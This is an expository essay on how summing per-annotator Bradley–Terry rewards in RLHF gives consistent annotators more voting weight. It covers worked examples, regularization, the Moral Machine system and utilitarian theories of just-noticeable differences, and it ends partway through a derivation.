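# How annotator consistency becomes voting weight when preference rewards are summed

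## Learning rewards from one person's choices

Reward learning from pairwise comparisons is a statistical method for working out how much people value things from the choices they make. A person sees many pairs of options and picks the better one in each. A fitting procedure then gives every option a number, called its reward, so that the person tends to pick the option with the higher reward. Psychologists, economists and people who rank sports teams have used versions of the method for decades. Developers of language models now use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of a model's answers and the developers then train the model to give answers with high rewards.

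One way to combine the rewards of people who disagree is to fit rewards to each person's choices separately and add them up. People who choose more consistently get rewards that lie further apart, so they have more influence on the total, although nobody decided that they should. Explaining this effect requires knowing what a reward measures and in what units.

### From choices to numbers

An annotator is a person who sees two options and says which is better. In RLHF, the options are usually two responses to the same prompt, and each record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easy. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably say that one response is better than another.

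To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which economists know as the binary logit. For annotator i and options a and b:

chance that i chooses a over b = σ(r_i(a) − r_i(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_i(a) is the fitted reward of option a for annotator i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This can be done by hand when the annotator compares the same two options many times. If they choose a in a share p of the trials, the reward of a minus the reward of the other option is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

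| How often the annotator chooses a over b | Odds | Reward difference r_i(a) − r_i(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Going from 50% to 75% takes 1.10 units of reward, and going from 95% to 99% takes 1.66, so a few percentage points make a large difference near certainty. The table has no row for 100%, because the odds are then infinite. This is inconvenient in practice with small samples, where an annotator may well pick *a* in all ten trials. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the logarithms with partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which gives ten out of ten a value of 2.93 on the table's scale.

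Reward differences add up across a chain of comparisons. If an annotator chooses a over b 90% of the time and b over c 75% of the time, the rewards could be 3.30 for a, 1.10 for b and 0 for c. The model then predicts that the annotator will choose a over c about 96% of the time, though their actual rate could be different.

Annotators rarely answer the same question ten times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that alignment datasets often hold only N/2 comparisons for N responses, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each response. Developers therefore make the reward a function of features of the text, such as the numerical representation that a language model computes for it, and estimate a coefficient for each feature. In the simplest version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in their survey *Reinforcement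 Learning from Human Feedback*, the coefficients come from a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The same reasoning as in the table applies, so an annotator who almost always favours the shorter of two answers gets a large coefficient on brevity, while one who does so 60% of the time gets a small one.

### What the choices pin down, and in what unit

Adding the same constant to all of an annotator's rewards doesn't change the choices they predict, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Rewards of 103.30, 101.10 and 100 predict the same choices as 3.30, 1.10 and 0, so developers have to fix the zero by convention. Choices also can't determine how the rewards of two groups of responses compare if no comparisons link the groups. If an annotator compares code only with code and poems only with poems, their choices give no information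 about how far a good poem's reward lies above a bad program's. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes this limit for rewards that span several domains.

Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the predicted choices. Doubling the three numbers above raises the predicted rate for a over b from 90% to almost 99%. Choices from an annotator who picks a nine times in ten therefore rule out the doubled rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same arithmetic in reverse. Simulated annotators with twice as much noise behave as though every pair of options were half as far apart, so their accuracy on a pair they had labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%.

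The Bradley–Terry model does fix a scale, and a standard derivation helps show what that scale measures. Suppose option a has utility u_i(a) for annotator i, meaning how good it is for them or how good they think it is. Each time they look at an option, they perceive its utility plus a random error, and they choose whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution of some width s, and the chance of choosing a over b is σ((u_i(a) − u_i(b)) / s). Sun and colleagues give this formula for players in a game and note that the fitted values can absorb the width.

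The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which s equals 1 (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, 2026). An annotator's actual s doesn't need to be checked, because setting s to 1 only means measuring that annotator's utility in units of their actual s.

It is handier to work with 1/s, the inverse temperature, which has the symbol β_i. A high value means little noise. Comparing the two formulas gives

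r_i(a) − r_i(b) = β_i × (u_i(a) − u_i(b))

and the choices pin down only the product on the right. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the point with temperature itself (the inverse of β_i): multiply the weights in a reward function and the temperature by the same positive number, and every choice probability stays as it was. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the scale to 1. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, adds a warning that is easy to forget afterwards, namely that a scale the data cannot identify still exists.

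A fitted reward is therefore measured in units of the annotator's own noise. A reward difference of 1.81 equals one standard deviation of the error in a comparison, whether that annotator's errors are small or large. The same strength of preference can thus get different fitted values for different annotators, much as two people with different strides count different numbers of paces across the same room.

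Consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated. Reward spread is how far apart one annotator's fitted rewards lie, measured by range (3.30 in the example above) or standard deviation. The two rise together because both grow with β_i and with the differences in utility. A wide spread can therefore come from a person who cares a great deal about the options or from one who simply makes few errors, and the fitted rewards look the same in both cases. Whether other evidence can separate these two causes is a harder question, and the answer matters a great deal.

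Liu and colleagues report that several research groups treat the inverse temperature as a measure of an annotator's reliability or expertise. They warn that a single number per annotator is crude, because the same person may be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

### One fit for everyone, or one fit each

In the usual RLHF pipeline, developers put all annotators' choices into one dataset and estimate a single reward function from it, rather than a separate r_i for each annotator. This pooled fit makes sense if the annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and differ only by mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind it, that annotators are interchangeable and conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common truth.

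Pooling makes less sense when people want different things. Suppose a hundred annotators compare a concise answer with a detailed one. Fifty choose the concise answer 90% of the time, and the other fifty choose the detailed answer 90% of the time. Each answer wins half the pooled comparisons, so the pooled fit puts the reward difference (concise minus detailed) at 0, the same as if all hundred people were indifferent. A separate fit, which estimates a reward function for each annotator from their choices alone, shows the disagreement by giving a difference of +2.20 for the first fifty and −2.20 for the rest.

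Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whom a pooled fit describes a "mythical user", whose utility best explains everybody's comparisons at once and who need not resemble anyone. The noise changes its meaning too. On the reading that Sun and colleagues give of pooled data, each annotator answers deterministically, according to their own bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the question. The unit of the pooled reward is then the scatter between people. In a separate fit it is one person's wavering from one occasion to the next. (A pooled fit also has its own way of weighting people, which Rawat likens to a hidden social welfare function, but that is a different mechanism from the one at issue here.)

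Separate fits need a lot of data from each person, and most datasets do not have it. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 data of LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of model answers: 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) names two main obstacles to learning individual rewards: the data from each user is scarce, and any single choice is only uncertain evidence of what the user prefers. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a full model per user is infeasible on data this sparse. Researchers instead assume that everyone's rewards are built from a few common components, and estimate from a handful of choices how much of each component a given person has. This is a compromise between the two kinds of fit, since each person's estimated rewards then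 depend partly on other people's choices. It still produces one reward function per person, and those functions still have to be combined.

### Adding the rewards up

If every user had their own assistant, nobody would need to combine anything. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for going in that direction, within safety limits that apply to everyone. But a leaderboard has to put models in one order, and a model that serves many people from one set of weights has to have some default behaviour. For such cases *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) sets out a procedure that estimates a reward function for each person, aggregates the estimates and computes a single policy from the result. (A policy is the rule by which a system picks its answers, in this case the language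 model itself.)

The most common target for the aggregate is the utilitarian choice, the option with the highest sum of utilities, u_1(a) + u_2(a) + … + u_n(a). Researchers often write the sum as an average, which ranks the options in the same way. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this target by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms, but concedes that the underlying theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, while RLHF deals with definite outcomes. The theorem most people have in mind is John Harsanyi's. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) concludes from it that maximizing a fixed linear combination of people's utilities leads to outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This property does not determine what the weights in the combination should be, and a plain sum sets them all to 1.

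Summing rewards assumes that one unit of difference means the same for everyone. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to every annotator and another worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The two tie on the utilitarian count only if the point that one half gains is as large as the point that the other half loses. The choice of unit can also decide the winner. If one annotator prefers a to b by 1 and another prefers b to a by 1.5, b wins by 0.5. If the first annotator's unit is halved, the same preference becomes 2 and a wins by 0.5.

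Shifting the zero point of one annotator's rewards doesn't change the ranking, because adding 100 to all of them adds 100 to every option's total. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* calls this property translation independence. A sum has it but lacks scale independence, so changing one annotator's unit can change the ranking. If rewards are multiplied instead of added, the ranking no longer depends on each annotator's unit, but it does depend on their zero point. Pairwise choices don't determine that zero point, so using a product also requires information that the choices don't provide.

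Theoretical work tends to assume a common unit. Gölz and colleagues let users have different utilities, but confine them to the range from 0 to 1 and give all users the same inverse temperature. Aiyer and Shao make the same assumptions and also assume that the analyst knows the inverse temperature. Under those assumptions, enough repeated choices from each person would recover utilities that can be meaningfully added. When inverse temperatures differ between people, each annotator's fitted rewards are in a different unit, and the raw sum adds these separately fitted rewards without rescaling them.

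Stretching one person's rewards preserves that person's order of responses, but it can change the order of the totals when those rewards are added to someone else's. This is easy to overlook if one is used to working with a single reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right to pick the best response, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. That is true only of a reward function used alone.

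Scale matters again when developers train a policy on the total. The standard objective rewards the policy for high-scoring answers and charges it for straying from the model that training started with. The charge is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. For a total reward R, the ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(R / τ)

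where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ equal to 1, an answer that leads another by 2.20 in total reward has its odds against that other answer multiplied by 9, and a lead of 4.40 multiplies them by 81. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability, and errors of aggregation that looked minor at the reward stage grow with it. The units in which each annotator's rewards enter the total therefore affect how hard training pushes, as well as which answer it pushes towards.

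## How consistency turns into weight in the sum

Suppose that annotator i answers so many comparisons that a separate fit reproduces their choice probabilities exactly. The difference between the fitted rewards of any two options is then β_i times the difference in utility, and therefore

r_i(a) = β_i × u_i(a) + c_i

where c_i is the same for all of annotator i's options. There is no other solution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the general version for the softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two options: no transformation except adding a constant leaves the choice probabilities as they were.

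Adding up over the annotators gives

raw sum for a = β_1 × u_1(a) + … + β_n × u_n(a) + a constant

The constant is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of utilities in which annotator i has weight β_i. An annotator with an inverse temperature of 6 moves the ranking as much as three annotators with the same utilities and an inverse temperature of 2 each.

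In the version of Harsanyi's theorem in *The Sign Estimator*, the utilitarian sum weights all users equally because social preferences must treat them symmetrically. A raw sum of fitted rewards has its weights inside the rewards, so it looks like Harsanyi's sum because no weights are written separately.

### One annotator against two

Suppose one annotator picks A over B 95% of the time and two others pick B over A 75% of the time. The fitted reward differences (A minus B) are 2.944 for the first annotator and −1.099 for each of the others, so the raw sum favours A by 0.75 even though two of the three annotators prefer B. The average choice rate also favours B, because A wins (95 + 25 + 25) / 3 ≈ 48% of comparisons if everyone answers equally often.

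Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so the raw sum is the logarithm of 19 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is the logarithm of about 2.1. The lone annotator outweighs the other two whenever their own odds of picking A exceed 9 to 1, or more than 90% of the time.

Most of the weight comes from the last few percentage points of consistency. When the lone annotator goes from 90% to 99%, the average choice rate rises by only three points, but the raw sum rises by 2.40, more than the other two annotators contribute together. One annotator at 99% outweighs four at 75%, and one at 99.9% outweighs six, although the difference between 99% and 99.9% would be hard to notice by watching them work.

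### Three options

With three options, the effect can reverse a whole ranking. Annotator 1 has utilities of 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, and an inverse temperature of 6. Annotators 2 and 3 each have utilities of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1 for C, and an inverse temperature of 2.

Annotator 1 chooses A over C 99.8% of the time, A over B 98.5% and B over C 86%. The other two choose C over A 88% of the time, B over A 80% and C over B 65%. On average across the three pairs, annotator 1's answers match their own order of preference 95% of the time, compared with 78% for the others. Sun and colleagues call an average of this kind order consistency and use it to measure annotation quality on a prompt. Each annotator's fitted rewards are their utilities multiplied by their inverse temperature.

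| Option | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Raw sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A wins, although two of the three annotators like it least. Annotator 1's utility for each option is 1 minus the utility that annotators 2 and 3 give it, so their combined weight of 4 cancels 4 of annotator 1's 6. The remaining weight of 2 gives the group the same ranking as annotator 1, which is A, then B, then C. If annotator 1's inverse temperature were 4, all three options would tie, and at any lower value the order would be C, B, A.

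### Two stories behind the same choices

Two quite different accounts of annotator 1 fit these choices equally well.

In the first case, annotator 1 is less noisy because they read every answer to the end while the others skim. All three annotators care equally, meaning that each one's best and worst options differ by 1 in utility. The utilities then add up to 1 for A, 1.7 for B and 2 for C, so the raw sum has picked A, the option that does the group the least good.

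In the second case, annotator 1 cares three times as much. All three annotators are equally noisy, with an inverse temperature of 2, and annotator 1's utilities are 3, 0.9 and 0. Perhaps the answers concern an illness that annotator 1 has and the others don't. The utilities now total 3 for A, 2.3 for B and 2 for C. The raw sums are twice these totals, so they correctly favor A, and annotator 1 deserves the extra weight.

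The choice probabilities depend only on the product of inverse temperature and utility. Since 6 × (1, 0.3, 0) equals 2 × (3, 0.9, 0), they are identical in the two stories. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help to decide between the stories, although other kinds of data might.

Intermediate explanations can produce the same fitted rewards. If annotator 1 cares twice as much as each of the others and has an inverse temperature of 3, the fitted rewards are again 6, 1.8 and 0, but the utilities add up to 2 for every option. So the option that maximizes total utility is A if annotator 1 cares more than twice as much as each of the others, and C if they care less than that, but the raw sum selects A in all these cases.

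Researchers mostly assume that inconsistency is a fault in the annotator, and the name they give the consistency parameter often reflects this. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), every response has one true score and each annotator has a temperature parameter, which the paper interprets as the annotator's commitment. The ideal value is 1, and at 0 the annotator labels at random. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls the corresponding number a rationality parameter. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model, where each annotator has a reliability factor and all of them judge the same underlying scores. Its method deliberately gives annotators with a large factor more influence in a pooled fit, where anyone can inspect the factor.

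The second explanation tends to be adopted less explicitly, through a modeling assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utilities but sets everyone's noise to 1 "for simplicity". This convention is common and shortens the algebra, but it means that any difference in reward spread must be a difference in how much people care, so a raw sum weights everyone correctly by definition.

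### How the number of answers adds weight

The fitted rewards of 6, 1.8 and 0 are based on an unlimited number of answers. With fifty answers per pair, annotator 1 would rarely or never choose against A. In about four out of ten such datasets, A would win all hundred of its comparisons, and the fit would have no finite solution.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) states that finite Bradley–Terry estimates exist only if every group of options wins and loses at least once against the options outside it. This condition fails when an annotator never rejects an option.

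Analysts therefore use a regularizer, an extra term or some invented data that keeps the estimates finite. One of Glickman's two methods adds a small number δ of fictitious wins to each side of every pair. After n unanimous answers for one option, the fitted difference is

ln((n + δ) / δ)

If we add half a fictitious win to each side, an annotator who gives five unanimous answers has a weight of ln(5.5 / 0.5) = 2.40, and one who gives fifty has a weight of ln(50.5 / 0.5) = 4.62. Both are perfectly consistent, but the second has almost twice the weight because they answered more often.

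| Unanimous answers | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1/98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.40 | 6.20 |
| 50 | 3.93 | 4.62 | 8.50 |
| 500 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 10.80 |

No row or column of this table is the correct one. Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely a second win should seem after a single win. An analyst who thinks 75% is reasonable gets δ = 0.5, and one who thinks 99% is reasonable gets 1/98. This is a sensible way to think about predictions, but when the estimates are summed, the choice of δ also determines how many people an unwavering annotator counts for. Suppose one annotator picks the same option in all fifty answers, while others each pick the other option in thirty of forty. The others each have a fitted difference close to 1.10 whatever the regularizer. The unanimous annotator outweighs four of them if δ is 0.5, and seven if δ is 1/98.

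The number of answers each annotator gives can by itself change the outcome of a vote. Suppose two annotators each choose B over A in five answers out of five, and a third always chooses A over B. With δ = 0.5, the first two together contribute 4.80 to B. The third needs 60 answers to match that, since ln(60.5 / 0.5) is also 4.80, and A wins from the 61st answer.

The effect fades for annotators who sometimes contradict themselves. With δ = 0.5, someone who picks A in three answers out of four has a fitted difference of 0.85, which rises to 1.07 after thirty out of forty and never exceeds 1.10 at the same ratio. Only unanimous annotators keep gaining weight. Small datasets contain many of them, because even a person who picks A only 90% of the time will pick it five times in a row 59% of the time.

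Other regularizers produce different numbers but the same pattern. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared rewards from the log-likelihood, shrinks large values more strongly. At a strength that matches δ = 0.5 for small differences, it gives 2.13 after five unanimous answers and 3.91 after fifty. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* describes each person by a vector of coefficients and caps the length of every vector at the same value B. The largest possible weight is therefore B, and annotators tend to reach it when a vector can reproduce their recorded choices without error. Annotators below the cap still differ in weight.

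Tuning the regularizer separately for each person gives consistent annotators even more weight. Glickman recommends cross-validation, which picks the δ that best predicts answers left out of the fit. If an annotator always chooses A, every left-out answer is also A, so cross-validation on that annotator's data alone selects the smallest candidate δ and hence the largest weight.

### The Moral Machine voting system

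In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate preference model to each of 1,303,778 annotators, whom they call voters, and averaged the results. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups of characters it should spare. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and how many of them were children, athletes or dogs.

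The system gives each annotator a vector with one coefficient per feature, and an outcome's utility is the sum of its features multiplied by their coefficients. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated each vector by maximum likelihood from that annotator's comparisons, averaged all 1.3 million vectors, and used the average to decide new dilemmas. Because utility is linear in the features, averaging the vectors ranks outcomes in the same order as summing the fitted rewards.

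The paper uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has normally distributed errors instead of Gumbel errors, and fixes the error variance at 1/2 for every annotator. This has the same effect as setting the scale to 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. The more consistent an annotator is, the longer their vector and the more weight it gets in the average. The paper describes no regularizer and no rescaling of the vectors before averaging.

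Fitting without a regularizer is a concern here because the average annotator made only about 14 comparisons. When there are fewer comparisons than features, some vector usually gets all of a person's answers right, and the estimate is then infinite. Judging from the counts, many of the 1.3 million fits probably had no finite solution, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If so, those annotators' weights depended on where the optimization software stopped. More data could have reduced an annotator's weight, because a longer record is more likely to contain a contradiction that makes the estimate finite. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models.

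Their stated ideal was the average of everyone's probabilities over rankings, which they describe as "giving equal importance to each voter". Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can have more than one vote's worth of influence on that average, however consistent they are. They found no straightforward way to compute the single vector that best matches this ideal, so they used the average of the utilities as a proxy and proved that the average vector best summarises that proxy.

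The proxy and the ideal can disagree, as they do in the example of one annotator against two. With two options, the ideal favours the one with the higher average choice rate, which is B at 52%. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the fitted differences are 1.64 for the annotator at 95% and −0.67 for each of the others, so the averaged utilities favour A.

Using the real data, Noothigattu and colleagues drew 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the average vector's choice with the winner under the ideal, with the Borda count as the voting rule. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that the weighting rarely changed the outcome there, and it suggests that no small set of enormous vectors dominated the average. It is weaker evidence about close contests, because many dilemmas of this kind are so lopsided that almost any rule would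 pick the same winner. A further test on simulated annotators gave 93.9% agreement, but it was a mild test of unequal weights because it drew all their vectors from one distribution in which lengths typically vary by only about a fifth.

There is a simple reason why large groups can escape the worst of the effect. For any option a,

average of β_i × u_i(a) = (average β) × (average u(a)) + covariance of β and u(a)

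The first term on the right ranks the options as equal weights would. All the distortion comes from the covariance, which measures whether people with high inverse temperatures also tend to like option a. If careful and careless annotators want the same things on average, the covariance is near zero and the ranking stays the same. In the example with three annotators, the covariance is strongly positive for A and strongly negative for C, because the only consistent person is also the only one who likes A. An analyst cannot tell from separately fitted rewards which case applies, because computing the covariance requires knowing β and u individually.

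Noothigattu and colleagues nearly raise this issue twice. They acknowledge that some visitors may be poorly informed or may not think for long, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the vectors are combined. Averaging over more people does cancel random errors in a vector's direction, but it doesn't correct the shortening, because a careless annotator's coefficients are all closer to zero on average. They also object to a parallel study of kidney exchange, which turned choice probabilities into weights for different types of patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, they write, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Much the same caution applies to their own vectors, whose lengths also come from choice probabilities.

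*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), the best-known criticism of the system, shows that when a majority and a minority disagree, averaging gives the minority less than its proportionate share of the disputed cases, even if everyone is honest. To keep the analysis simple, the paper lets people report their vectors directly and requires every vector to have length 1, which makes all annotators equally consistent. Without that requirement, the minority can dominate. A minority of 30% whose vectors are three times as long as the majority's supplies 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of the total length, so the average leans towards the minority.

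Some later work with the same data uses approvals instead of averaging. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one Bradley–Terry vector per country, so a long vector may mean only that a country's residents agree with each other. But each country then approves its top 20%, 30% or 40% of the options, and the vector's length doesn't affect which options those are.

A DeepMind project by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, is closer to the usual RLHF setting. The team had people in Britain write down their opinions on political questions, and trained a language model to draft statements that a small group could agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with a draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The team assumed "for simplicity"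 that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants", which a raw sum also requires.

The weights arise a little differently in Bakker and colleagues' system, because a single reward model serves everyone and its only information about each person is the opinion they wrote. One person's inconsistency therefore can't shrink that person's rewards. But if people who hold a certain kind of opinion rate drafts erratically, the model will presumably learn a narrower spread of rewards for everyone who writes something similar, and that point of view will count for less in the average. Bakker and colleagues also converted participants' seven-point ratings into pairwise choices before training, so a 7 against a 1 was recorded the same way as a 5 against a 4. They removed the ratings of participants who had scored the same drafts too differently the second time, which gave those ratings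 zero weight.

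## View one: decisive people count for more because more is at stake for them

Someone who can't tell two answers apart will choose between them more or less at random, so their fitted reward difference is close to zero and they have almost no effect on the raw sum. That seems right if the choice makes no difference to them. A blind annotator whose screen reader garbles a table in one answer when reading it aloud will pick the other answer nearly every time and have a large effect on the sum, which also seems right. On this view the weighting needs no correction, because it gives people the most influence over the comparisons that matter most to them without anyone having to ask how much they care.

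Economists have an old argument for a very similar rule. In this argument, the smallest difference a person can notice is one unit of utility, and every unit counts equally, no matter whose it is.

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness need a unit for adding one person's happiness to another's. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), took one from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. He wrote that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Under his rule, giving a group of people a pleasure with n times as many increments above zero is as good as giving the smaller pleasure to a group n times the size. A person who perceives three increments of difference between two outcomes therefore counts for as much as three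 people who perceive one each.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which reprinted the essay, Edgeworth said that the equality of these smallest increments cannot be proved. He compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases nobody can distinguish count as equally likely. This is fairly weak support, because people stop treating two cases as equally likely once they learn of a relevant difference.

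The principle leads to unequal treatment wherever people differ in sensitivity, and Edgeworth readily accepted this. He argued that people who get more pleasure from the same means should receive more of them, until the next increment would give more pleasure to someone less sensitive. He also expected that utilitarians would rather give extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness than give everyone an equal vote.

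A raw sum of fitted rewards has much the same effect as a plural vote, but it at least starts from each person's own choices. Edgeworth, who had no such measurements, inferred capacity from a person's supposed place in the order of evolution and used it to justify the privileges of rank, talent and the male sex. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that this hierarchy was part of the theory from the beginning. In an 1877 book, Edgeworth had already denied that Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla, should count for one, and then considered similar weights for groups of humans.

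Estimating sensitivity from people's choices avoids guessing it from their class or sex, but the estimate may still reflect schooling or practice. Edgeworth knew this objection from the earlier writer William Thompson and dismissed it by appealing to heredity.

### From the unit to the sum

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, derived the equal counting of noticeable differences from an axiom about majorities. Under this axiom, x is better for society than y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y, with a slightly different condition for odd numbers of people. People count as preferring an option only if they notice the difference, so the rest may be worse off under x if their losses are too small for them to notice.

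The derivation can be shown with four people. Suppose persons 1 and 2 each gain the largest amount they would fail to notice, and persons 3 and 4 each lose the largest amount they would fail to notice. If the gains were slightly larger, half the people would notice an improvement and nobody would notice a loss, so the axiom would count the change as good. If the losses were slightly larger instead, it would count the change as bad. If social welfare varies continuously, the original change must therefore leave it unchanged. The same reasoning applies if persons 1 and 3 then gain and persons 2 and 4 lose.

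| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Person 1 has gained two units, person 4 has lost two, and social welfare is the same as before. Since any two people could have had these roles, a unit must count equally for everyone, and social welfare is the unweighted sum of units. Critics suspected that society's ranking would be circular if people could not notice some differences. Ng and Singer (1990) replied in *An argument for utilitarianism* that society's indifference at each step is exact, so the steps can be chained together, unlike a person's failures to notice a difference.

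Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same sum from an axiom that doesn't count heads. Their paper appeared in *The Economic Journal* in 2019. It builds on an observation that Duncan Luce made in 1956. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes, however many grains are already in the cup, but can certainly taste the difference that a few thousand make. Being indifferent between neighbouring cups therefore doesn't make the drinker indifferent between the first cup and the last. Luce called preferences of this kind semi-orders. A utility function u_i and a threshold δ_i describe them:

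person i prefers x to y exactly when u_i(x) − u_i(y) > δ_i

The threshold is the person's just-noticeable difference in utility. (It is unrelated to the δ that stood for fictitious wins.) Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference a person detects 75% of the time.

A semi-order contains information about the size of the gaps between options, unlike an ordinary preference ranking, because every utility function that fits the choices puts the same number of δ_i steps between two options. Multiplying u_i and δ_i by the same number leaves the implied choices unchanged, so the ratio u_i/δ_i measures utility in a unit set by the person's own choices rather than by the analyst.

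Argenziano and Gilboa give each person their own bundle of goods and let society have a semi-order too, with utility u_0 and threshold δ_0. They call their axiom Consistency, which is unrelated to whether annotators repeat their answers. When only one person's bundle changes, the axiom requires society to prefer the new situation if and only if that person does.

To see why this leads to addition, raise person i's utility by exactly δ_i. They don't notice, so society can't have a preference either, and u_0 rises by at most δ_0. If the increase is a sliver larger than δ_i, they do notice, so society must prefer it and u_0 rises by more than δ_0. Since u_0 has no jumps, a step of exactly δ_i must raise it by exactly δ_0. Nothing in this argument depends on who person i is or how well off the others are. Each step by each person therefore adds the same amount to society's utility, and after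 any number of steps the result is

u_0(x) = c + δ_0 × (u_1(x_1)/δ_1 + … + u_n(x_n)/δ_n)

where x_i is person i's bundle and c is a constant. A person's weight is 1/δ_i, so someone who notices smaller differences has more weight. The formula is exact for situations that lie whole steps apart. For anything in between, the theorem guarantees only that u_0 is continuous and rises with everybody's utility.

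The words "and only if" require society to be no more sensitive than the person whose bundle changes. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that without those words, the axiom would allow various weights for different people, or a formula that isn't a sum.

Their case for the resulting weights rests on everyday moral judgments. A disabled driver notices every hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. A starving person notices the benefit of ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who consumes $500 a day would probably not notice an extra dollar. Weights of 1/δ_i agree with most people's judgments in both cases.

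Economists had long doubted that choices could support comparisons between people. Argenziano and Gilboa quote a textbook on the "increasing degree of pure faith" involved as the comparisons become more ambitious. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes this doubt to the influence of logical positivism in the mid-twentieth century, which left economists without an accepted language for information about utility beyond what standard revealed preference provides. Argenziano and Gilboa answer part of the doubt with semi-orders, which make it meaningful to say that one person gains two steps while another loses one. They are clear that this doesn't by itself commit society to siding with the person who gains two, since that commitment comes from the axiom.

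### Fitted rewards as counts of just-noticeable differences

The theorem is about thresholds, while the Bradley–Terry model is about random errors, but the 75% convention connects them. An annotator chooses the better of two options 75% of the time when their fitted rewards differ by ln 3, or 1.10. A fitted difference is β_i times a utility difference, so

β_i × δ_i = ln 3, and therefore 1/δ_i = β_i / ln 3

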